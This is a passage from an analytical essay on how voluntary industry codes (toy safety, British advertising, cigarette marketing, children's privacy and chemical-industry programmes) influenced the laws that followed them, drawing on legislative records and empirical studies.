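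Congress kept the standard's requirements but applied them to every toy maker and importer selling in the country. It also required children's products to be tested by independent laboratories and raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations to $15 million. Congress adopted the industry standard for most hazards, but in the same Act it went further on those that had frightened the public, setting its own limits where it did not trust the existing ones. It cut the permitted amount of lead in paint from 600 to 90 parts per million and restricted phthalates, a group of chemicals that soften plastic.

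Congress also made ASTM's later revisions of F963 binding by default. ASTM notifies the Commission of a revision, and the new text becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission determines within 90 days that it does not improve safety. The Commission used this power to keep the old toy chest requirements in force when the 2008 edition left them out.

### What difference authorship makes

The toy committee wrote tests that manufacturers could carry out and a legislature could adopt unchanged. British officials described what they wanted companies to achieve, without having to settle how each company would do it or what it would cost. This let the officials be more ambitious than Ofcom later was, especially on new images and grooming, but it left Ofcom with few sentences precise enough to enforce.

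Authorship is only one possible reason for this contrast. A laboratory can measure a toy's sharp edge, but no comparable test exists for a grooming conversation. F963 had also been revised for more than twenty years when Congress adopted it, while the interim code was just over four years old when Ofcom's code replaced it. Neither text was the work of one side alone. Six technology companies, for example, had helped shape the principles that Britain copied.

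Who wrote a voluntary code affects what its resemblance to a later law can prove. If a government wrote both the code and the plan for the law, similar wording may show only that the government did not change its mind. An industry's text that appears in a statute was first written outside the legislature, though legislators might have arrived at the same requirement anyway.

The way a voluntary code becomes binding also affects who can change the rules afterwards. Before Ofcom amends a code, it has to consult children's representatives, victims, human rights experts and others, and then get the draft past a minister and both Houses of Parliament. ASTM's committee can change American toy law by revising its own standard, so long as the Commission does not object within 90 days. The American process keeps the rules up to date with much less effort, but toy makers help write the first draft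 of every change to the law that binds them.

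## Advertising codes and the legal role given to self-regulators

A legislature can also keep the body that runs a voluntary code and give it a role under the new law. It can send complaints to that body first, so that a public authority handles only those the body fails to resolve. It can also let a regulator contract out its work to the body, or let the body run a safe harbour like the one that comes with Ofcom's online safety codes. The voluntary measure then affects who enforces the law, even if it doesn't affect what the law forbids.

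### Misleading advertisements in Britain

The British advertising industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962 to apply its code to advertisements outside broadcasting. The ASA could tell an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement and ask publishers to refuse it, but it could not fine anyone.

Pressure for a law came partly from Europe. In 1978 the European Commission published a draft directive on misleading advertising that would have let complainants ask a court to ban an advertisement. Britain won two changes before governments adopted the directive in 1984, as the minister John Butcher told the Commons (Hansard, 1988). The first let a country leave complaints to a public authority whose only power was to apply to a court. The second let that authority require complainants to try other established channels first, including self-regulatory bodies.

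Britain used both options. Under *The Control of Misleading Advertisements Regulations 1988* (1988), the Director General of Fair Trading, a public official, could seek a court order against a misleading advertisement. But the Director could first require complainants to show that they had gone to an established body, given it a reasonable chance to act and not received an adequate response. The Director also had to consider the desirability of encouraging self-regulation. The regulations were in force from 20 June 1988 until 2008, according to HMSO, the government's publisher. A minister's answer in Hansard (1989) shows that the government was by then referring most complainants to the ASA or to local trading standards officers.

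The negotiating record makes this an unusually clear case of a voluntary system shaping a law. The first draft gave self-regulators no role, a government that liked its existing system asked for one, and the final text included it. The industry's code had much less effect on what counted as misleading, because that definition came from the directive. The regulations did not cover offensive advertisements, which made up 12% of the cases that reached the ASA in 1986, so the industry continued to police those on its own.

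It is less clear that the ASA's place in the regulations made them weaker. The Labour spokesman Austin Mitchell complained that an industry working party had stayed close to the trade department at every stage. Mitchell thought that telling the Director to encourage self-regulation amounted to granting a power and asking that it not be used. But Labour had also wanted a legal power to support the ASA, not replace it. John Fraser, the consumer minister until 1979, had worked on similar rules and described almost total agreement between the parties and the industry. Fraser did think a Labour government would have made the rules more severe.

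The ASA gained something too. Butcher expected it to use the Director's new powers as a warning to advertisers who refused to cooperate.

### The food advertising law and the ASA's reading of it

In 2004 Ofcom contracted the ASA to handle complaints about television and radio advertisements. The government chose a similar arrangement for less healthy food. The Health and Care Act 2022 provided for a ban on advertising these products on television between 5.30am and 9pm and in paid online advertising at any time. Ofcom is the statutory regulator and appointed the ASA as the frontline regulator.

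Industry codes already limited advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar (HFSS) where children made up a large share of the audience. The Act removed the audience condition, but it covers only products that are in one of 13 categories and fail a nutritional scoring test.

The government first proposed the junk food advertising ban in 2018. In 2021 it expected the ban to take effect by the end of 2022, but it later postponed the start to January 2024 and then to October 2025. *Mind the gaps*, a report by the British research foundation Nesta, counts eight consultations during the process. After one of them, and after feedback from industry, ministers dropped companies' own websites, social media and marketing emails from the ban. Lord Bethell, a member of a House of Lords scrutiny committee, called successive governments' failure to implement the policy "highly disappointing" in Food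 Manufacture's *Lords Committee slams delay to junk food ad ban* (2025).

The last delay arose from a dispute over brand advertising. The ban applies to advertisements for an "identifiable" less healthy product, but a brand can advertise without showing a product, as when a chocolate company shows its name and a family at Christmas but no chocolate. Companies understood from draft guidance, which the ASA put out for consultation in December 2023, that they could still run such advertisements, and some planned campaigns accordingly. In early 2025 the ASA adopted a more cautious reading, under which an advertisement that showed no product might still break the law if people could reasonably associate it with one, as they might when a brand is known mainly for a single snack.

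The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry had founded and paid for, was now reading the law more strictly than the industry wanted. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, explained in *Advertising of less healthy food and drink products* (2025), a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the rules "must reflect the law". Under a purely voluntary code, the industry could have rewritten the rule itself, but it now had to persuade ministers to change the law.

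Food and advertising groups wrote to the government, and the media minister met the ASA and Ofcom twice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2025). On 22 May 2025 ministers announced that they would explicitly exempt brand advertising and move the legal start date from 1 October 2025 to 5 January 2026 to allow time for the exemption. Advertisers and broadcasters, with the support of online platforms, promised to comply from 1 October anyway.

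### What the government and industry exchanged

| | Law due on 1 October 2025 | Pledge from 1 October 2025 | Law from 5 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for an identifiable less healthy product | Banned at the restricted times and online | Firms promise not to run them | Banned at the restricted times and online |
| Advertisements showing only a brand | Disputed | Allowed | Exempt |
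| Enforcement | ASA, with Ofcom behind it | None | ASA, with Ofcom behind it |

The health minister Baroness Merron said in a written answer, published as Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2025), that the government had agreed the solution on the basis of the industry's commitment. The direct exchange was therefore a three-month delay in return for a pledge covering those months. The pledge kept most of the planned restrictions in place over Christmas. Firms lost little, because they were giving up advertisements that the law was about to ban anyway, and in return they got certainty about brand advertising.

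The industry's lobbying explains the exemption better than its pledge, which probably did not cause it. According to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Food*, officials approached the industry shortly before the announcement so that it would have time to agree its commitment. By then the industry had been objecting to the ASA's reading for months. The pledge did make the delay easier for ministers to defend.

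The exemption weakened the law only if the 2022 Act had already covered some brand advertising, as the ASA's cautious reading suggested. Ministers insisted that the Act had never covered it and that Parliament had understood this, in which case the exemption only removed a doubt. The Obesity Health Alliance, a coalition of health groups, replied that Parliament had never explicitly excluded brand advertising and accused ministers of capitulating to industry. No court had settled the question before ministers changed the law.

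Nobody enforced the pledge. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *less healthy foods advertising restrictions* notes that the ASA refused to process complaints until the law took effect. Baroness Walmsley, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected in Parallel Parliament's *Advertising Restrictions on Less Healthy Food* (2025) that unmonitored voluntary measures provide no evidence for later policy. This is a real drawback of the pledge, because monitoring could have let the government compare three months of voluntary compliance with the first three months under the law.

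The exemption came into force on 31 October 2025. It lets a company advertise its brand or a range of products, even if the range includes less healthy ones, provided the advertisement does not depict a specific less healthy product. The UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025) describes how ministers changed the draft after a three-week consultation. They loosened it by letting companies keep advertising existing ranges that share a name with a less healthy product, as long as the brand was in use before 16 July 2025. They also tightened it by making clear that a logo or cartoon character can depict a product. LexBlog reports that a Lords committee wanted close monitoring of the shared-name rule because it was a "potential loophole".

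### The first year of the restrictions

The addition on characters soon mattered, when the ASA ruled that July against an Instagram advertisement for M&M's (West, 2026, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley's under new HFSS rules*). The ASA decided that one of the advertisement's two cartoon characters, the oval yellow one, depicted a specific product, Peanut M&M's. It also ruled against the chicken chain Morley's for promoting meal deals, but cleared Domino's, Papa John's and Uber Eats. Bhowmik (2026), in *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules*, reports that the ASA found Mars in breach again in December.

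Less healthy products now appear in fewer Christmas advertisements. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports that XR, an advertising technology company, found identifiable less healthy products in 23% of the 73 Christmas advertisements it examined from 2024 (about 17) and in 2% of the 54 it examined from 2026 (one). The samples are small, and the 2026 sample stops at 23 November, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Business Quarter gives no equivalent figure for 2025, which would have shown how much changed under the pledge alone.

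Companies may show fewer products on screen without cutting their marketing much. Nesta estimates that the restrictions cover £190 million of advertising, or 8% of what companies spent on food and drink advertising in 2024. That share could fall to 1% if companies move money to billboards and brand campaigns. Brand campaigns already made up 36% of spending before the law began. Nesta's estimates are projections based on spending before the ban and assumptions about how companies would respond. *Are Junk Food Ads Banned in the UK?*, by the youth campaign group Bite Back, found that many of the biggest food chains reach young people through their own social media accounts, which the ban does not cover.

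How much this matters for health depends on whether brand advertising makes children eat more. In the House of Lords, Lord Krebs cited a study by Emma Boyland of Liverpool University. In the study, advertisements showing only a brand raised young children's later food intake by 130 calories, the same as advertisements showing products. Nesta considers an effect likely but describes the evidence as limited and mixed. If Boyland's result is right, a company that switches from advertising products to advertising its brand could keep much of its influence on children's diets while obeying the law.

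The government still uses its 2021 estimate that the restrictions will remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. It declined to publish a new assessment because, in its view, brand advertising had never been part of the policy. A review of the effect on childhood obesity is due before October 2030.

Ministers can tighten the law without changing the ASA's role, for example by applying a stricter nutritional score to advertising. They published such a score in January 2026 but had not applied it by October, according to Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026). In advertisements shown during the final of the television show *Britain's Got Talent*, the Alliance found seven identifiable products in the regulated categories that passed the current score, and estimated that six would fail the new one.

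### The American cigarette code

American cigarette companies adopted their advertising code under a much more immediate threat, and Congress never gave it a legal role. On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements. The companies announced their code in April. It barred advertising aimed at people under 21 and any health claim that its administrator had not approved. The administrator, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine a company up to $100,000.

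The code required no health warning, and the FTC went ahead with its rule in June. Congress then replaced that rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed in July 1965.

| | Industry code, 1964 | FTC rule, 1964 | Act of 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on packs | None | Smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases | Smoking "may be hazardous to your health" |
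| Warning in advertisements | None | Same as on packs | None, and no authority could require one before July 1969 |
| Advertising aimed at the young | Barred | No provision | No provision |

Lobbying is a more direct explanation for the softer warning, which cannot have come from the code because the code had no warning for Congress to copy. The companies opposed the FTC's rule and had powerful allies from tobacco-growing states. For them, a mild label on packs was worth accepting if it stopped federal agencies and individual states from demanding something stronger.

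The code is more likely to have influenced the part of the Act on advertising. The companies could cite it as evidence that they were already controlling their advertisements, and legislators who wanted to help them could do the same. If so, the code helped keep mandatory warnings out of advertisements for at least four years. But broadcasters and publishers also stood to lose money if warnings drove cigarette advertising away, so they had reason to resist the FTC's rule with or without a code. The FTC had seen the same code and still wanted warnings, so the difference between its decision and that of Congress owes more to who lobbied each body than to the code's content.

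The major manufacturers did not all stay in the code for long. Lorillard left in 1966, and no public authority could make it return.

By 1969 the ban on advertising warnings was about to expire, and the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, proposed to ban cigarette advertising from television and radio. The companies offered to withdraw their advertisements themselves if Congress protected them from antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to stop advertising might have been illegal. They also had a reason to leave because, since 1967, the commission had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to give significant time to the case against smoking.

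Congress instead passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, signed in April 1970, which banned cigarette advertising on television and radio after 1 January 1971. The Act also strengthened the warning on packs and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The companies' offer made the broadcast ban easier to pass, but the offer came after the regulator's own proposal. The 1964 code contributed little to the ban because it restricted the content of cigarette advertisements but still allowed them on the air.

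### Children's privacy and the safe harbour

American rules on children's privacy combine an industry code with a statutory role for the body that wrote it. The advertising industry founded the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974 to review advertising aimed at children. By 1997 CARU had added guidelines on collecting children's personal information online, under which advertisers were to make reasonable efforts, given the latest technology, to ensure that parents gave permission.

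In 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information from children. Only 23% told children to ask their parents first, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over what the site collected. The FTC asked Congress for a law, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October.

COPPA requires sites to obtain "verifiable parental consent" before they collect personal information from children under 13. It defines this consent as any reasonable effort, given the available technology, to make sure that a parent is told about the collection and agrees to it. This wording is very close to CARU's, which is decent evidence that CARU's guidelines anchored the law. CARU has also described its guidelines as the basis of the Act, but it has an interest in claiming credit. By 1997 the FTC was holding workshops with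 industry and privacy groups and publishing its own views on parental consent, so both texts may have drawn on the same discussions.

The Act went beyond the guidelines in other ways. It applied to every commercial site aimed at young children, whether or not the site's owner had joined a self-regulatory program. It gave parents a right to see what a site had collected and to stop further use. The FTC could seek fines and state attorneys general could sue, whereas CARU could only publish its findings and refer a company to the authorities. Poor take-up of the guidelines helped the case for a stronger law, and their wording may have helped Congress write it.

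Congress also created a safe harbour for companies that follow an industry group's FTC-approved guidelines. Under the FTC's rule, a programme must give children at least as much protection as the rule itself, check its members independently and have effective ways to discipline them. CARU won the first approval in 2001. It may have influenced Congress in 1998, but by 2001 it had to fit its guidelines to the law.

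Regulators have found serious weaknesses in this arrangement since then:

- In 2014 the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which also ran a COPPA programme, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks of companies displaying its privacy seals.
- In 2017 TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle with New York's attorney general, who found that it had not checked children's sites properly for illegal tracking.
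- In 2020 the games company Miniclip settled FTC charges that it had claimed to belong to CARU's programme until 2019, although CARU had ended its membership in 2015.
- In 2021 Aristotle gave up its programme after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring members well enough. The FTC removed it from the approved list.

The Miniclip case is mainly evidence against the company, because CARU had already removed it from its programme. It also shows that for years parents could not easily check which companies belonged to a programme. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to require programmes to publish their member lists and report more to the agency.

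These cases point to a problem with incentives. Companies pay the programme that checks them and can choose among several, so a strict programme risks losing members to a lenient one. The cases cannot show how often certified companies break the rules.

### When the state gains a lever

Giving an industry body a legal role protects the industry's own rules most when the law accepts whatever the body decides. The British regulations of 1988 came fairly close to doing this. The Director General could go to court if the ASA handled a complaint badly, but could not rewrite the ASA's code or appoint someone else to run it. As long as the ASA dealt adequately with most complaints, its system stayed in place.

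The state gains more control when the law sets the content of the rules and the industry body only applies them. Under the food restrictions, for example, the ASA cannot relax the nutritional score and must consult the Health Secretary before it publishes guidance. But this control does not always make rules stricter. In 2025 ministers used their power over the law to overrule the self-regulator's cautious reading, which benefited the industry. A firm that fails to persuade the self-regulator can still lobby the government, just as it could if a public agency enforced the law.

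The power to dismiss the body also matters, especially when a replacement is available. The FTC could drop Aristotle without much disruption because other programmes could take its members. Ofcom would find it much harder to drop the ASA, because it would have to replace the staff and procedures of a body that has handled advertising complaints for more than sixty years. But the competition that makes a COPPA programme easy to replace also gives it a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay it. The FTC can use its power well only if it learns which programmes are lenient, and it did not require programmes to report annually until 2013, twelve years after it approved the first one.

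## Chemical industry programmes and the laws that followed

Like the FTC, legislators need to know how a voluntary programme has performed before deciding what to do about it. Firms' spending on the programme suggests what a law would cost. When firms fail to supply facts, legislators have a reason to give an agency the power to demand them. The number of firms that stayed out shows how many only a law would reach. Good results can also weaken the case for a law, as the models of forestalling predict. Since the 1980s, American chemical companies have joined several programmes that produced such evidence.

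### Responsible Care and its codes

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical makers in Canada responded by creating Responsible Care. The main American trade body, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in October 1989. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of the programme.

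The American association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains why it later began to regulate them itself. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company damaged the reputation of them all.

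Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes described how firms should organise their work but set no specific targets. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

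### Effects on pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other firms, using the public register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, 130 of which were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

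Larger, better-known and dirtier firms were more likely to be members. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut their emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have influenced non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined.

When they instead compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, which limited what this test could detect. The study offers no evidence that Responsible Care sped up members' progress, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

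Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier firms chose to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted each plant's membership partly from the circumstances of its owner's other plants. For example, Dow Chemical might join because a plant in New Jersey was under local pressure, but that pressure should not by itself change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

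The size of that increase is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found a rise of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in some models and no significant change in others. The method also assumes that lessons learned at one plant do not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at the company's other plants. But neither version found that members cut pollution more than similar non-members did.

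The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. To correct for firms' choice to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which might push a firm into the programme but should not affect its accidents. The assumption about accidents is open to doubt, because a firm under such pressure might replace old equipment and make its plants safer. When they matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

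The difference is probably because an explosion stops production, injures a company's own workers and makes the news, while routine releases mostly harm people outside the plant. King and Lenox argue that the association was protecting the industry's reputation rather than the environment. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident harmed others in the industry more after a major crisis and less after the industry set up its programme.

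Legislators might therefore have left the industry alone if they saw only the accident results, or concluded that the programme was for show if they saw only the pollution results. The accident results support leaving process safety partly to the industry, but not pollution control.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The association replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and gave member companies until December 2005 to have independent auditors certify it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.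 Checking that a company has a safety system may not make the system work better.

| Study | Facilities | Years | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, pollution | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Members' pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, accidents | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 member plants |
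| Li and colleagues, certification | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No significant change in accidents |

### Two laws that Responsible Care did not prevent

Congress created the register of toxic releases in 1986 through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Responsible Care began in the United States three years later, so it could not have prevented that law. It also did not prevent Congress from amending the Clean Air Act in November 1990, about a year after the programme began, to require accident-prevention plans and new limits on hazardous air pollutants.

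The programme may still have been an attempt to stave off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that the researcher Michael Givel used confidential industry documents to argue that it was a publicity effort with that aim. Those documents are evidence of what the industry wanted, but they don't establish whether the programme prevented regulation. The evaluations don't establish that either, because they studied plants rather than legislation.

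The main objection to this verdict is that the programme could have prevented stricter measures than those that passed, such as compulsory outside audits of every plant or a cap on total releases. If nobody drafted such measures, there would be no record of them. The 1990 amendments might also have gone further if the industry had had no programme of its own to point to. Both are possible, but showing either would require a draft or letter in which a legislator gave up a stricter measure because of Responsible Care.

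Influence in the other direction is much easier to show. King and Lenox could evaluate the programme only because the 1986 law had forced both members and non-members to report their releases. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Without these reports, legislators would have had to rely on what members said about themselves.

### What leading plants do, and what the law then requires

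The 1990 amendments also used firms' actual performance as evidence of what a law could reasonably demand. They required the EPA to base limits for hazardous air pollutants on the plants that already controlled them best. For existing plants in a large category, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%.

Suppose a category has 50 plants and the best six emit an average of 10 units per tonne of product, while a typical plant emits 40. The limit can be no laxer than 10. If a voluntary programme had first brought those six plants down to 5, the limit could be no laxer than 5. The other 44 plants would face a stricter limit because of the six plants' voluntary cuts, even if no legislator knew about the programme. This is the opposite of the models in which voluntary action makes regulators less demanding, because the statute requires officials to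 base the limit on what firms have shown to be possible.

The EPA's 33/50 programme, which targeted the chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied, was well placed to have this effect. It asked companies to cut their releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Congress had already told the EPA to regulate most of these chemicals as air pollutants, so it is hard to tell whether firms were responding to the programme or preparing for the rules. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some economists find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others find them useless or even harmful.

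There is better evidence that 33/50 affected how regulators enforced existing law. The economists Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008) that participating firms received fewer environmental inspections. Some programmes offer this reward explicitly. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention a Mexican scheme in which firms certified as clean can delay inspections and possible fines.

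So 33/50 probably weakened enforcement against its members without changing the text of the law. This would have been good targeting if members had become cleaner, because inspectors could visit worse firms instead, but whether they had is disputed. An agency that inspects firms less because they have joined a programme is also less likely to find out that the programme isn't working.

### Missing data and the power to demand it

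Legislators did not know how dangerous many chemicals were because nobody had published the basic tests. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA require testing, but only through a lengthy rulemaking. Before it could require tests, the agency also usually needed enough data to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it.

In 1998 the EPA reported that companies made or imported nearly 3,000 chemicals in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. It found publicly available results for a full set of basic screening tests for only 7% of these chemicals, and no public results from those tests for 43%. That year the agency, the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to sponsor chemicals and publish the missing information. Companies eventually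 sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals through the Challenge or a parallel international effort.

Participation was broad for a voluntary programme, and it produced far more data than the EPA had obtained by compulsion. But a few hundred chemicals had no sponsor. In December 2000 the EPA proposed a rule to require tests on 37 of these, but the final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17. The Challenge was also limited to chemicals made in large volumes. It covered their hazards but not how people come into contact with them, which a regulator also needs to know to estimate risk.

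In June 2016 Congress rewrote the 1976 Act. The EPA can now order a company to test a chemical when it needs the information to set priorities or evaluate a risk, without first writing a rule or showing that the chemical may be dangerous. It can also charge companies fees towards this work, and Congress extended that authority in September 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

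The Challenge probably strengthened this part of the law a little. It showed that companies could produce basic data on thousands of chemicals, which made it harder to call testing impractical. The unsponsored chemicals then illustrated the limits of the old powers, because the EPA had spent more than five years on a rule for 17 of them.

The case against this verdict is that Congress had stronger reasons to act. A 2006 European Union law required companies to register chemicals with safety data before selling them. American states were restricting individual chemicals, and the industry wanted one federal decision in place of many state ones. The 2016 Act partly met this demand through preemption, which limited what states could do about chemicals the EPA had evaluated. These pressures would very likely have produced a reform without the Challenge, although perhaps with less attention to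 testing. The Challenge may also have delayed the reform, because for several years officials could answer complaints about missing data by saying the programme was filling the gaps.

### A security code that reached 7% of facilities

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might release toxic gas from a chemical plant. At 123 sites in the United States, the worst such release would have put more than a million people at risk, according to *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. No federal law explicitly required plants to protect themselves against attack. The EPA thought it could interpret the Clean Air Act as allowing it to require such protection, but it feared that companies would challenge this in court, and officials decided to seek a new law.

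In 2002 the American Chemistry Council added a security code to Responsible Care. Members had to rank their facilities by risk, assess how an attacker might succeed, and make improvements. GAO's staff visited plants that had added fences, cameras and guards. Outsiders such as insurers or local police had to confirm that a plant had made the improvements, but nobody had to check that the assessment was sound or that the improvements were enough.

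The council's members ran about 1,000 of the 15,000 facilities that held enough dangerous chemicals to need an accident plan, or roughly 7%. An EPA official told GAO that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at facilities that used chemicals, such as water treatment works and fertiliser suppliers, rather than at those that made them. A programme limited to members of a chemical makers' association therefore left out most of the danger, however conscientious those members were. Some other trade associations wrote their own codes, but in 2005 GAO still called the industry's overall preparedness unknown.

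Officials cited these gaps in arguing for a law. In October 2002 the heads of homeland security and the EPA said that voluntary efforts alone were not sufficient and backed mandatory assessments for all 15,000 facilities, but Congress took another four years to act. Government Executive's *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (2003) reported that the industry had so far fought off mandatory legislation while the administration let it pursue voluntary measures.

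### What the security law kept and what it changed

President Bush signed the law on 4 October 2006, as section 550 of a spending act. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), published the following April, put it into effect.

| | Industry code, 2002 | Section 550 and the 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Members of the association, and of others that adopted the code | Facilities that the department judges to be high-risk |
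| Kind of duty | Rank sites, assess weaknesses, make improvements | Submit to screening, assess weaknesses, write and carry out a security plan |
| Level | The company decides what is appropriate | Performance standards that rise with the risk |
| Who verifies | Outsiders confirm that improvements exist | The department reviews plans and inspects sites |
| Penalties | Possible loss of membership | Fines and orders to close |

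The sequence of duties is nearly the same in both columns, which looks like anchoring, but the code and the rule also had sources in common. In July 2002, the Justice Department and a federal laboratory published a method for assessing a plant's weaknesses, and the association let members use it. Since the 1990s, the EPA's accident rules had also required plants to assess hazards and write a prevention plan. As in the home-battery example, Congress could have written the same text without the industry's help.

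The provision on alternative security programmes is better evidence. It let the department accept a privately established programme that met the law's requirements. Congress would have had little reason to write this if no such programmes had existed. The provision gave the industry less than the safe harbours in online safety and children's privacy did, because the department still had to approve each facility's submission. After consulting on a draft, the department also changed the circumstances in which it would accept an alternative programme.

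Section 550 allowed the department to reject a plan only if it failed to meet the performance standards, not because a particular security measure was present or absent. This preserved the freedom that companies had under their own code and temporarily settled the most bitter dispute about the law. ISHN's *How secure are chemical plants* reported that Senator Jon Corzine had sponsored a bill that would have required plants to switch to safer chemicals wherever possible. Supporters of that approach argued that terrorists cannot release a gas that a plant no longer stores. The industry replied that security officials were not qualified to redesign chemical processes, and that making one site safer could move the danger elsewhere, for example by requiring more deliveries by road.

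The department could not order a facility to switch to safer chemicals or processes, but under the 2007 rule a facility that reduced its risk far enough could ask to leave the programme. This gave some companies an incentive to hold less of a dangerous chemical. It did not help where changing the process cost more than complying.

On this evidence, the code shaped the law's use of industry programmes and, probably to a small extent, the kind of duty it imposed. The code also strengthened the law's coverage and enforcement by exposing how many facilities a trade association could not reach. Congress closed only part of that gap, because it exempted public water systems and wastewater works, which were among the facilities GAO had named. The bar on requiring particular measures made the law weaker than Corzine's bill. Lobbying explains that bar better than the code does, because companies would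 have opposed compulsory changes to their processes even if they had not already put up fences.

The code may have contributed more to the delay than this suggests. If plants had been doing nothing, Congress might have found the wait harder to defend and passed a law in 2003. However, the officials closest to the programme were asking for a law throughout, so the code had evidently not satisfied them. According to GAO, the department admitted that it relied primarily on voluntary efforts because it lacked the authority to do more.

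### The lapse in 2023

Congress made the security law temporary and had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House passed a two-year renewal by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The programme expired on 28 July. If the law had been permanent, one senator's objection would have left the existing rules in place, but because the law needed renewal, the objection let them lapse.

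Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* described the industry's alarm at the lapse, and the American Chemistry Council has supported bringing the programme back, according to the compliance firm 3E. One reason is that the law let companies have workers checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. No voluntary code could offer this, because private firms cannot see the list.

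As of September 2026 the programme had not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published that month, reports that the programme had covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities and was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended. The vetting cost the government around $500,000 a year, about a dollar per person. Companies now decide for themselves what security they need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, offers free help through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock, but it limited some services in 2025. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. GAO recommended that CISA find a voluntary way for companies to have workers vetted, but CISA did not agree.

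The lapse could have shown how much of a compulsory programme firms keep up once they are free to stop, which would help anyone deciding whether to restore the law. However, CISA has not assessed the effects and can no longer require companies to carry out security assessments. When GAO asked to examine the inspection data from before the lapse, it found that CISA no longer kept them in a form that was easy to review.

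## Missed targets and firms that want their rivals bound

Officials who wanted a chemical security law could point to the thousands of plants that the industry's code did not cover. If an industry promises a measurable result by a fixed date and misses it, legislators can also use the shortfall to argue for a law. Firms that have already paid to comply with a voluntary measure may support a law too, because they can gain if their competitors have to pay as well.

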